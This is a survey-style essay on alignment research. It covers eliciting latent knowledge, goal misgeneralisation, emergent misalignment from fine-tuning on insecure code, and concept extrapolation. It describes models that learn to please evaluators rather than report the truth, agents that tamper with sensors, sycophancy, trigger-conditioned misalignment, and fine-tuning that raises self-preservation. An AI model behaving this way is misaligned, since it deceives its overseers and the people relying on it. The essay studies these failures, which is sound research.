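An obvious method is to add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

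- A direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that answer.

If a thief leaves the camera showing a fake image of the diamond, the direct translator will answer that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator will answer that it is still there. One wrong label in training would favour the human simulator, because it would reproduce the mistake. Christiano and colleagues think the strawberry article describes essentially the same difficulty, but they mostly set wrong labels aside because they think developers have promising ways to remove or tolerate errors. They worry more that even perfect labels wouldn't favour the direct translator.

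"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers ways to get more informative labels. For example, someone could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the case, knowing what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would get this case wrong, but one that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of would get it right. The second reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody has discovered.

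### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on a system's answers can't guarantee honesty. They represent the world as a network of variables that influence each other, and the system, or agent, answers questions about their values. Four definitions matter most:

- A variable is latent for the developers if they can't observe it, so their feedback can't depend on it directly.
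- An agent is robustly capable on a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them.
- An answer is honest if it is the value that the agent considers most probable, given what it observes.
- An evaluation simulator is an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider true.

The agent earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise.

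One result is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, since the agent earns reward by matching the evaluator's verdict. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the evaluator presses the wrong button 3% of the time for no predictable reason, the agent's best guess about the verdict is still its best guess about the truth.

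Their main theorem covers an evaluator who never makes a mistake in training but would make one in some other situation. The proof goes like this:

1. Consider two goals: giving the true answer, and giving the answer the evaluator would accept.
2. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same behaviour is best for both goals there.
3. An agent that pursues the evaluator's approval as well as possible in every situation therefore earns the highest possible reward in training.
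4. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce this agent instead of an honest one.
5. In a situation where the evaluator would be wrong, this agent gives the wrong answer.

Suppose an engineer correctly labels thousands of simple programs as working or faulty. A system trained on those labels may learn to spot faults, or to predict what the engineer would say. The two goals lead to different answers when a program's fault is too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the system predicts the engineer's verdict in that case, it shows goal misgeneralisation, which means that it competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations after that goal matched the intended one in training.

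Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, that each question clearly names one of them, and that the agent isn't mistaken about what it observes. These assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice, which strengthens the main theorem. The result about learnable mistakes also requires that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward, so it doesn't cover a robot that can put a plastic strawberry in front of the evaluator.

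The main theorem assumes that a strategy is "indifferent" between two agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem shows that success isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't give a probability of failure, and it would hold even if 999 in 1,000 training runs produced an honest agent. It doesn't apply if developers have good reason to think their training method favours honest agents, or if they can choose between agents by examining how they work inside.

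### Which mistakes do models learn?

Experiments support the distinction between random and learnable mistakes. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that small models learning addition still performed well when random numbers replaced up to 80% of the correct answers in a training set. Mistakes made by models did more harm than random ones in similarly accurate training sets, presumably because they had a pattern. The wrong digits tended to begin near the front of the number.

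Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained language models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability and split the rest among the possible wrong ones. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%, though smaller models showed no preference for it. When all the errors of a type followed one false rule, models of every size gave the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

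In a later test with larger models, Krestnikov kept the possible errors the same and changed only the method of choosing among them in the training text. When the models could learn the method, the correct solution's share fell from 55% to 43%. But for a model trained on one particular false rule, the share was still 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. The models had no earlier training, so the results may not apply to a model that has already learned arithmetic from better sources.

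*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that developers usually assume a weaker supervisor only has to bring out what a stronger model has already learned. A 2023 study by Burns and colleagues, described in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026), offers some evidence for this. In it, strong models learned from a weaker model's labels and avoided some, but not all, of its errors.

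In the simple mathematical setting of *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026), a student trained on supervisors' labels inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both of two possible worlds, but the student's is 3 in the world where it can't represent their largest error and 6 in the world where it can. Capable systems can probably represent most human mistakes, so they would probably inherit them. Li and Cai also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data may not reveal which world the student is in, so developers need some labels they know to be correct.

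### Favouring the simpler concept

Neural networks tend to learn simple concepts over complex ones, and "strawberry" seems simpler than a model of someone's eyesight, attention and habits. A network can therefore learn "strawberry" despite a limited number of labelling mistakes. Suppose the chance of learning a concept halves with each extra bit in its description, and the person's judgement takes 1,000 more bits to describe than strawberries do. If three in every hundred cases were mislabelled fakes, "strawberry" would remain the more likely concept for about the first 5,100 labels. If every label were correct, it would remain more likely however many labels there were.

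Developers can therefore gain a lot by reducing labelling errors. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising a reporter only when people are confident that another answer is better, and training a second AI system to point out how a label might be wrong. They also note that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is acceptable.

But the honest reporter may not be the simpler one. If the predictor represents the vault as a huge number of atoms, translating their positions into "the diamond is in the room" could take a very complicated function. The human simulator only needs a model of a person, which doesn't get more complicated as the predictor grows. A rough model of a person can also be very simple, such as "agree with the user". Harris and colleagues give this kind of flattery as an example of a simple habit that can earn a lot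 of reward.

### Limiting what a system learns about the labeller

Developers could try to stop a system from using its knowledge of the labeller. Arbital describes a learning method that looks for a direct relation between the object and the label, without going through the labeller's psychology. But a description of the object can become so detailed that it includes the psychology anyway. For instance, a system might learn "red, with seeds that look real from two metres away", which includes a fact about human eyesight. Arbital suggests the problem may still be solvable, perhaps by limiting how complex the concept of a strawberry can become.

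Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar idea for the SmartVault. The predictor should calculate where the diamond is before it calculates what the camera will show, so developers could penalise reporters that rely on later steps of the calculation. Their counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera before deciding whether to take the diamond. The predictor can then calculate what people will believe before it calculates what is true, so the penalty could favour the human simulator.

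Harris and colleagues took the opposite approach and told the system about the labeller's weaknesses. Their model was given a one-digit sum with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was right. When the answer was wrong, disagreeing earned 1, while agreeing earned a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how suggestible the labeller was. If these numbers average 1, a model that isn't given them earns the same on average from either response, so the researchers included the labeller's suggestibility in each prompt. In the final test, the prompt gave the labeller's suggestibility as 0%, a level that had never appeared in training.

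The model wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% after training without this information. That average covers nine runs, and the method worked in six and failed in three. The model wrongly agreed 47.4% of the time before this training, so the experiment mainly tested whether the method could remove an existing habit. A perfectly strict evaluator of one-digit sums accepts only correct answers, so the results can't show whether the model learned to report the truth or to satisfy a stricter judge.

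### Looking inside the system

The human simulator and the direct translator reach their answers in different ways, so developers might be able to tell them apart by examining how they work. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this approach to the vault, aiming to distinguish cases where the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay from cases where it forecasts only that the diamond will appear to stay.

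In a simple network, a researcher might find a single neuron that is active when the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues warn that it could instead be a neuron for "a person thinks the diamond is in the room", though the researcher might be able to tell which from its connections to other neurons. They expect much more trouble when a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internal state. A researcher searching through such functions could find one that looks right but doesn't represent the concept.

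*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) considers models that can answer as a truthful character or an untruthful one. If the truthful character's knowledge is present in the network whichever character is answering, researchers may be able to read it even when the model gives a false answer. But each character's knowledge may be present only when that character is answering.

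*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes another option, an algorithm that replaces the labeller's verdicts with labels the model generates itself. The model labels a set of cases, and the algorithm corrects any labels that contradict each other. It then repeatedly trains the model on part of the set and has it relabel the rest, so that the labels become easier to predict from one another. This avoids copying a particular labeller's mistakes, but a set of labels can be consistent and still wrong. For example, a model that learned from human writing might very consistently label cases by what most people would say.

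Even correct labels can teach a model to follow the labeller. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports on models that researchers trained to admit when their answers were false, in the hope that the models would then also admit to hidden objectives. On hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, training its admissions to match the truth largely removed its honesty about hidden objectives, while training them to match what the model believed restored most of it. If a model believes its wrong answer, a label that calls the answer false rewards the model for saying something it doesn't believe. To avoid this, trainers need to know what the model believes, which is what they hoped to learn by asking it.

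## Which features do trained systems carry over to new cases?

Researchers can train a system on ambiguous examples and observe what it learns, which philosophers could only argue about. Most of these experiments train a system on examples in which two features always occur together, then test it on cases in which they don't.

### The coin and the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tested an agent in CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, it could be anywhere the player could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

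The coin is often on the way, so an agent that ignores it will still pick it up fairly frequently. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. This small difference may be due only to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

"Go to the end" is ambiguous, since the agent could have been heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. But the part of the system that estimates future points gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not there was a coin. Two parts of one system had therefore learned different features, neither of them the coin, from the same examples.

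When only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. That would be 2,000 levels in a training set of 100,000, the size used in the 2023 experiment. But slight variation isn't always enough. In another experiment, an agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position near the corner during training didn't fix this until the area was quite large.

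### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, a term they took from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, who define it for any learning system. The feedback in training must have been correct, and three things must be true in the new setting:

- The system is capable of achieving the intended goal, meaning that a little tuning would be enough to make it do so.
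- Its behaviour doesn't fit the intended goal.
- Its behaviour fits some other goal, which it also fitted in training.

The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally, but it excludes systems that stop working. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a failure of capability. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that gets stuck.

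Langosco and colleagues also propose measuring the difference by comparing how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it followed a fixed rule without one. In a small grid world, the comparison gave a 99.99% probability that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got lost when its starting point moved, the probability was 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

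Shah and colleagues describe five cases:

| Task | Training | New situation | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect apples and avoid monsters | 25-step games, with monsters nearly always present | 200-step games, in which the monsters run out | Kept collecting shields it no longer needed |
| Cut down trees, which regrow faster when more are left | The agent was too clumsy to cut down many | The agent became skilled | Cut down almost all the trees |
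| Work out sums such as *x* + *y* − 3 | Ten examples, each with two unknowns to ask about | Sums with no unknowns | Asked questions like "What's 6?" |
| Visit coloured spheres in the right order | A partner showed the right order | The partner showed a wrong order | Followed the partner and lost points |
| Answer questions helpfully and harmlessly | Probably mostly harmless questions | A question about shoplifting | Gave detailed advice |

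In the monster game, the training contained evidence for the intended goal, because the agent earned points for apples and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields lost few points while monsters were around. An agent trained on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

The shoplifting case, from an OpenAI model called InstructGPT, is doubtful. Its labellers had instructions to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred answers like this one. If so, the feedback was wrong, and the model learned what that feedback rewarded. The sphere case is more convincing because nobody designed it to go wrong, and the agent's input showed that it was losing points. Shah and colleagues designed most of the other cases to show the problem, and they acknowledge that such cases reveal little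 about how common it is.

### Colour, shape or green light

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The agent seems to have generalised by colour, whereas two-year-olds learning a new name generalise by shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They noticed that the game shrank its pictures before the agent received them, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. After they corrected this, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem.

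The likely explanation is that an agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green light, so a yellow line shows up in both the red and green grids, and an agent can learn to find it in either. An agent that uses the green grid will see a green line much as it saw the yellow one, while an agent that uses the red grid will go for the yellow gem instead.

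When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the background black and offered a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly between the two. An agent's choice in that test accounted for about half of the variation (R² = 0.56) in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. So many of the agents were probably using a concept that was roughly "bright in the green grid", and a trainer who asked only whether they had learned colour or shape would have missed it.

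These agents differed only in their random seed, which set their starting values and training mazes. A rare seed can also produce an unusual preference. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

Chance affects which rule a network learns more in some types of network than in others. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* describes a task in which a counting rule and a hierarchical rule both fit the examples. For example, given a line of brackets, a counting rule would check that there are as many closing brackets as opening ones, while a hierarchical rule would check that the brackets are properly nested. LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Transformers, the type behind today's language models, learned different rules depending on their random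 seed and settings.

Langosco and colleagues suggest one reason a network might learn an unintended feature instead of the intended one: the unintended feature may be simpler for the network. Moving right, for example, is probably simpler than recognising a coin. "Simple" here refers to the numbers the network receives, and the green grid shows that this can differ from what is simple to describe in English.

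The other reason is that the unintended feature may come up more often, which makes it easier to learn from. In one experiment, an agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest required a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

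### Insecure code and old bird names

Language models start fine-tuning with many concepts learned in pretraining, their initial training on huge amounts of text. A narrow set of examples can therefore fit some very broad concepts. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that after 6,000 such examples, a model may praise dictators and recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

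These examples fit both "write code with security holes" and something like "be an assistant that harms people". Betley and colleagues separated the two concepts by fine-tuning on nearly identical code, with requests that said it was for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the difference must have come from what the requests implied about the assistant's intentions.

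Most answers were still normal. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, and in 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in OpenAI's GPT-4o but found it consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. Measurement may explain part of the disagreement, since the same paper reports that the rate changes substantially when a different judge scores identical answers. It proposes comparing each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, which would also show how much of the change is just a loss of ability.

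Researchers also disagree about which concept a model learns first. Schreiber and Goldstein found that broad misbehaviour appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. In a second set of experiments, with medical data, stopping training early avoided the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) mentions a study in which researchers argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on one task alone. Both claims could be right if a model quickly learns to produce insecure code but has difficulty learning to be harmful only when it writes code.

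In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a similar effect, which they called weird generalisation, from harmless examples. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names made it answer as if it were in the nineteenth century. The examples fit both "use the old names for birds" and "answer as someone from that time would". A person would probably think only of the first, but the second may be just as natural for a model trained on a great deal of old writing, where those names presumably appeared alongside other signs of the period.

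### What pretraining made familiar

Nadaf compares two explanations of emergent misalignment. In the first, a model treats the training examples as evidence about what kind of author would produce them. It learned in pretraining that people who do one kind of harm often do others, so it shifts towards writing like a generally harmful author. In the second, the misalignment spreads beyond code by accident, because some of the internal changes that help the model write insecure code also affect its answers to unrelated questions.

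Nadaf tested them on one model with 14 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, the model read the same text twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was dangerously reckless and once with an instruction that the speaker was careful. Since the words were identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The differences were similar in four unrelated subjects, including code and sport. Nadaf then intervened on this pattern:

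- Removing it throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing.
- Adding it to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that the model already had something like a concept of a reckless speaker and that fine-tuning made use of it. Spreading the same amount of bad data over four subjects also increased the broad misbehaviour. People make a similar inference when they learn a new word, applying the word more widely if they have seen it used for three breeds of dog than if they have seen it used for three Dalmatians.

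The evidence for the first explanation is incomplete, though. Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so this result doesn't show that a model can learn the narrow behaviour and the broader misbehaviour separately. And in this model, the teaching version of the code didn't reduce misbehaviour. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on the teaching version.

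Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, obtained a similar effect without changing the model. They put harmless biographical facts about Hitler, written as questions and answers, into a language model's prompt. After about ten facts, the model identified itself as Hitler, and its score for good behaviour on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. This could not have been an accidental effect of training, so the model must have inferred a character from the facts. The result doesn't prove that fine-tuning works the same way, but it shows that a model can make such inferences.

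Other work also suggests that pretraining strongly influences which feature a model carries over to new cases. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to them would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule, but found no strong run in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

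The random seed used in pretraining can affect how well a model generalizes from fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) tested two sizes of language model, each with ten versions that differed only in their pretraining seed. The researchers fine-tuned each version on facts about invented people, cities and countries, such as which city someone lives in and which country the city is in. On questions that required combining two facts, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% among the smaller models and from 30% to 54% among the larger ones. When the researchers trained the worst small model to imitate some of the internal activity of a better one, its accuracy rose from 22% to 40%, so the difference lay at least partly in how the models represented what they had learned.

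### Training one value at a time

Developers usually want to teach values like honesty and fairness, so they need to know how training on one value affects the others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Claude's constitution and trained separate copies of four models on 49 of them, one value per copy. The training used either 4,000 pairs of better and worse answers or a set of model-written answers that followed the value. They then tested every copy on all 66 values, using 11,188 situations in which two values lead to different actions.

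Their measure of transfer depends on how often the model sides with a value before training (*a*) and after it (*a*′):

- If the rate rises, transfer is (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*).
- If it falls, transfer is (*a*′ − *a*) / *a*.

For example, if training on fairness raises the rate of siding with honesty from 60% to 80%, the transfer score is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, because training has closed half of the gap to 100%. A score of −1 means that the model never sides with honesty after training.

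The researchers tested several ways to predict these scores before training. One method compared the written descriptions of two values, on the assumption that values with similar descriptions would affect each other more. Its predictions had almost no correlation with the actual transfer (0.05). Other methods compared the model's internal activity when it was applying each value in particular situations, and the best reached 0.45. No method based on similarity could have exceeded about 0.89, because such methods predict the same transfer from value A to value B as from B to A, and the actual amounts differed.

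Two values that sound alike to a person may have quite different internal representations in the model. This also affects how consistently a model sticks to a set of values. Liu and colleagues trained 64 copies of a model on different sets of six values, then inserted a message into each conversation that made the model appear to have already acted against its values. Models whose six values had similar internal representations were more likely to stick to them (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the descriptions of the values didn't significantly predict this.

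In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured similar side effects for 24 traits in three models. Fine-tuning on only 50 examples of one trait often shifted others. Averaged over all their methods, the typical shift in an untrained trait was about a quarter as large as the shift in the trained one. Some effects were unwelcome. Training models to claim to be sentient raised their self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations, and training them to cooperate raised their compliance with harmful requests by 0.84.

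Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on almost any trait moved a model in a characteristic direction. One of the three models complied with more harmful requests after training on traits other than cooperation, by an average of 0.56. It was drifting back towards its state before its developers had trained it to be an assistant. Much of the effect of the cooperation examples may therefore have come from weakening that earlier training, rather than from anything the model learned about cooperation, such as "do what people want".

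Running the same experiment on other models best predicted the side effects of fine-tuning on a trait, with a correlation of 0.71. Predictions from known correlations between human personality traits reached 0.32, and forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35. The agreement between models suggests that something they share, such as similar pretraining text or the examples themselves, determines much of the result. Hunter and colleagues can't fully separate these causes, because no set of written answers shows only one trait. They also ran each experiment only once.

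What a model carries over depends on the training method as well as the trait. Models rewarded for showing a trait had a quite different pattern of side effects from models given examples of the same trait to copy, with a correlation of 0.42 between the two patterns.

### Too broad and too narrow

A learned concept is too broad if it covers cases the trainer didn't intend, and too narrow if it leaves out cases the trainer did. In emergent misalignment, models generalise too broadly, at least for a trainer who wanted only insecure code. The models that learned separate facts about people and cities but couldn't combine them generalised too narrowly. Hunter and colleagues mention another well-known case, in which models that learn "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

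A learned concept can also be too wide and too narrow at once. In CoinRun, where the intended goal is to get the coin, "go to the end of the level" includes ends without coins and leaves out coins anywhere else. Training on fewer cases or stopping earlier wouldn't help here, because the agent needs a different concept, not just a wider or narrower one.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found many such mistakes in Tülu 3, a language model whose training data is public. About 250 of its training examples correct a false assumption in a question about an invention, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" Every question of this form in the training data had a false assumption. After training, the model wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

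The researchers then trained models with different numbers of these examples. The models were less likely to reject true facts when the researchers either removed some of the false questions or added true ones with correct answers. They still rejected false ones more than 90% of the time. Like the marble that wasn't "tove", the true questions ruled out a concept that the original examples had left open.

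Other accidental features were unrelated to a question's meaning. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single set of programming problems, and Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested computer code. When the researchers rewrote logic questions in the style of a data-extraction exercise, Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. A different model without Tülu 3's training hardly changed.

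Models can learn a narrow condition when the examples make it clear. Hunter and colleagues note that when Betley's team trained models to write insecure code only after a particular trigger, the models were broadly misaligned only when the trigger was present. The examples with and without the trigger taught the models when to misbehave but didn't limit the misbehaviour to code.

### From experiments to deployed models

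Most of these experiments use small agents, or models fine-tuned on a single kind of example. Developers of commercial models mix many kinds, but Murray and colleagues' results suggest that mixing doesn't always cancel out accidental patterns. Only 220 of Tülu 3's about 940,000 training examples taught it who had made it, yet it sometimes claimed that its makers had also created other companies' models.

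The researchers found similar mistakes in commercial models from 2025. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. When the researchers reworded the prompts, the models usually still made the mistakes tens of percent of the time. However, the researchers found these mistakes with a program that searches for prompts that cause trouble, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users encounter them. Outsiders also can't check which training examples are responsible for the commercial models' mistakes, although they can for Tülu 3.

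At least one developer has traced such a problem to its training data. Ye and colleagues report that after Claude Opus 4.7 was released, a set of business-skills examples used to train it turned out to have made it more dishonest. Anthropic used this finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

Reading the examples beforehand might not have prevented this. Ye and colleagues searched for training sets that look ordinary but have unexpected effects, and collected 6,575 across eight kinds of behaviour. Many also affected models of other sizes and from other developers. When machine-learning researchers read 64 of the sets and tried to pick out a behaviour that each would cause, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. Because Ye and colleagues were looking for surprising sets, their results don't show how common such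 sets are, but they do show that a harmful set can look harmless to an expert.

Testing the trained model is more direct, but someone has to think of the right test. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. It may have learned to book restaurants instead of arranging whatever kind of meeting she prefers, and every test before 2020 would have given the same result whichever of the two it had learned. They point out that many conditions always stay the same throughout training, such as the absence of a major world war, and that any of them could later change.

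## What should a learner do when its examples do not decide a new case?

A system that has learned to book restaurants from years of dinners with friends doesn't have to keep booking them during a pandemic. If it can tell that its examples no longer settle what to do, it could work out which concepts fit them and ask someone to choose one. It could also act only in cases that closely resemble its examples, or try to extend the concept as people would.

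### When the features of a concept come apart

Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) explains that this definition worked because people whose hearts stopped also became permanently unresponsive, among other things. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient out of bed the next day. A police robot with the old concept would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing deaths.

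Stuart Armstrong, who studies such cases at the company Aligned AI, and his colleagues use four terms for them:

- Model splintering is when features or concepts that worked in one picture of the world break down in another.
- Value splintering is when this makes a goal, preference or reward function invalid.
- Concept extrapolation is extending a concept to the new setting while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.
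- Value extrapolation is concept extrapolation applied to a goal or value.

For example, developers might reward an AI system for lowering the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, as measured by a network of sensors. If the system learns to tamper with the sensors, their readings no longer match the actual amount of carbon dioxide, and the system's reward function has splintered.

Franklin and colleagues argue that every concept outside mathematics is a collection of correlated features, so any of them could splinter if those features stopped occurring together. Most changes are trivial. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong notes that a car in a new colour is obviously still a car. But "temperature" has split into two concepts, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold, and the ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no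 real successor in modern physics.

### Sorting cases and defining a concept

In *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, Armstrong argues that neural networks learn distinctions when people want them to learn definitions. A distinction separates members from non-members among the things a learner expects to meet, whereas an ostensive definition starts from examples and generalises to a natural category.

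Suppose every dog someone has seen was small and black, and nothing else that size was black. "Small and black" then perfectly distinguishes dogs from everything else they have seen. Later, they travel and see white poodles and small black rocks. If they extend the distinction to these new cases, they will count the rocks as dogs and exclude the poodles, whereas if they extend the definition of a dog, they will end up with the usual concept.

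People confuse the two as well. Plato supposedly defined humans as featherless bipeds, until Diogenes plucked a chicken and called it Plato's man. Plato added "with broad flat nails" to the definition rather than accept the chicken as human, so he must already have had a concept of humans that his definition failed to capture.

The contrast is useful, but "small and black" and "dog" both fit the first dogs, so calling one of them natural assumes that the learner already favours it. Armstrong allows that a concept may have several natural extensions, and he explains where some of the learner's preference could come from. A person who has never seen a dog but knows other animals will recognise it as a living thing and expect it to move and change its pose. A learner with that background has a reason to group a black dog with a white poodle rather than with a rock.

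### The order in which new cases arrive

Extending a concept in stages can give a different result from extending it all at once. Armstrong imagines someone who knows only small black dogs entering a world that also contains wolves and Saint Bernards, and later a world with all kinds of animals. In the middle world, they might reasonably count wolves as dogs or exclude Saint Bernards. Once they are used to this new concept, they extend it, instead of the original, to the last world.

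| Route from small black dogs | Final concept |
|---|---|
| Straight to all animals | Dogs |
| Accept wolves and Saint Bernards, then meet all animals | Dogs and wolves |
| Reject Saint Bernards, then meet all animals | Small dogs |

One reader commented that such order dependence was plausible in general but less so for dogs, and couldn't think of a more intuitive case. The doubt is reasonable, because someone who had met every kind of animal would see many ways dogs resemble each other more than they resemble wolves, and could correct the earlier mistake.

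Suppose a learner accepts anything within 3 units of the average of what it has already accepted, and starts with one example at 10. If it judges 12 and 14 together against that example, it accepts 12 and rejects 14. If it accepts 12 before judging 14, the average rises to 11 and it accepts 14 too.

A learner can avoid this by going back to its original examples whenever its world grows. Armstrong similarly suggests that a person who wants diamonds could start from the setting in which people first collected them. But going back would also discard any improvements made along the way. Armstrong's favourite example of successful extrapolation is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the people who wrote that sentence didn't intend. People got there by building on earlier extensions of the idea.

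### Asking when the candidates disagree

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem of inductive ambiguity identification, which is how a system can detect that its training data don't settle a case and ask a person only when necessary. In a parable they recount, an army trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that would detect the lack of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about one.

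One approach is KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". The learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and answers only when they all agree. Otherwise it says that it doesn't know, and a person supplies the answer. In the simplest case, one of the hypotheses is right and the person's answers are reliable. The learner then never makes a mistake, and if it starts with ten hypotheses, it needs at most nine questions, because each answer rules out at least one.

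However, that guarantee holds only if the list is short and includes the right concept. If the list held all sixteen candidate concepts for the blocks, the learner would have to ask about every unlabelled type. Taylor and colleagues note that efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and that the useful guarantees fail if none of the hypotheses is correct.

### Using new cases to find the rivals

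Unlabelled cases can shorten the list of candidate concepts, because a learner only needs to distinguish between concepts that disagree about cases it will meet. If the only unfamiliar blocks in the block robot's warehouse will be large red cubes and large blue balls, its sixteen candidates reduce to four.

Armstrong describes learning this from a simple image task. Each picture labelled "zero" shows two handwritten zeros, stacked vertically, and each picture labelled "one" shows two stacked ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of each digit would also work as a feature. Unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can differ, while the curves within each digit still appear together.

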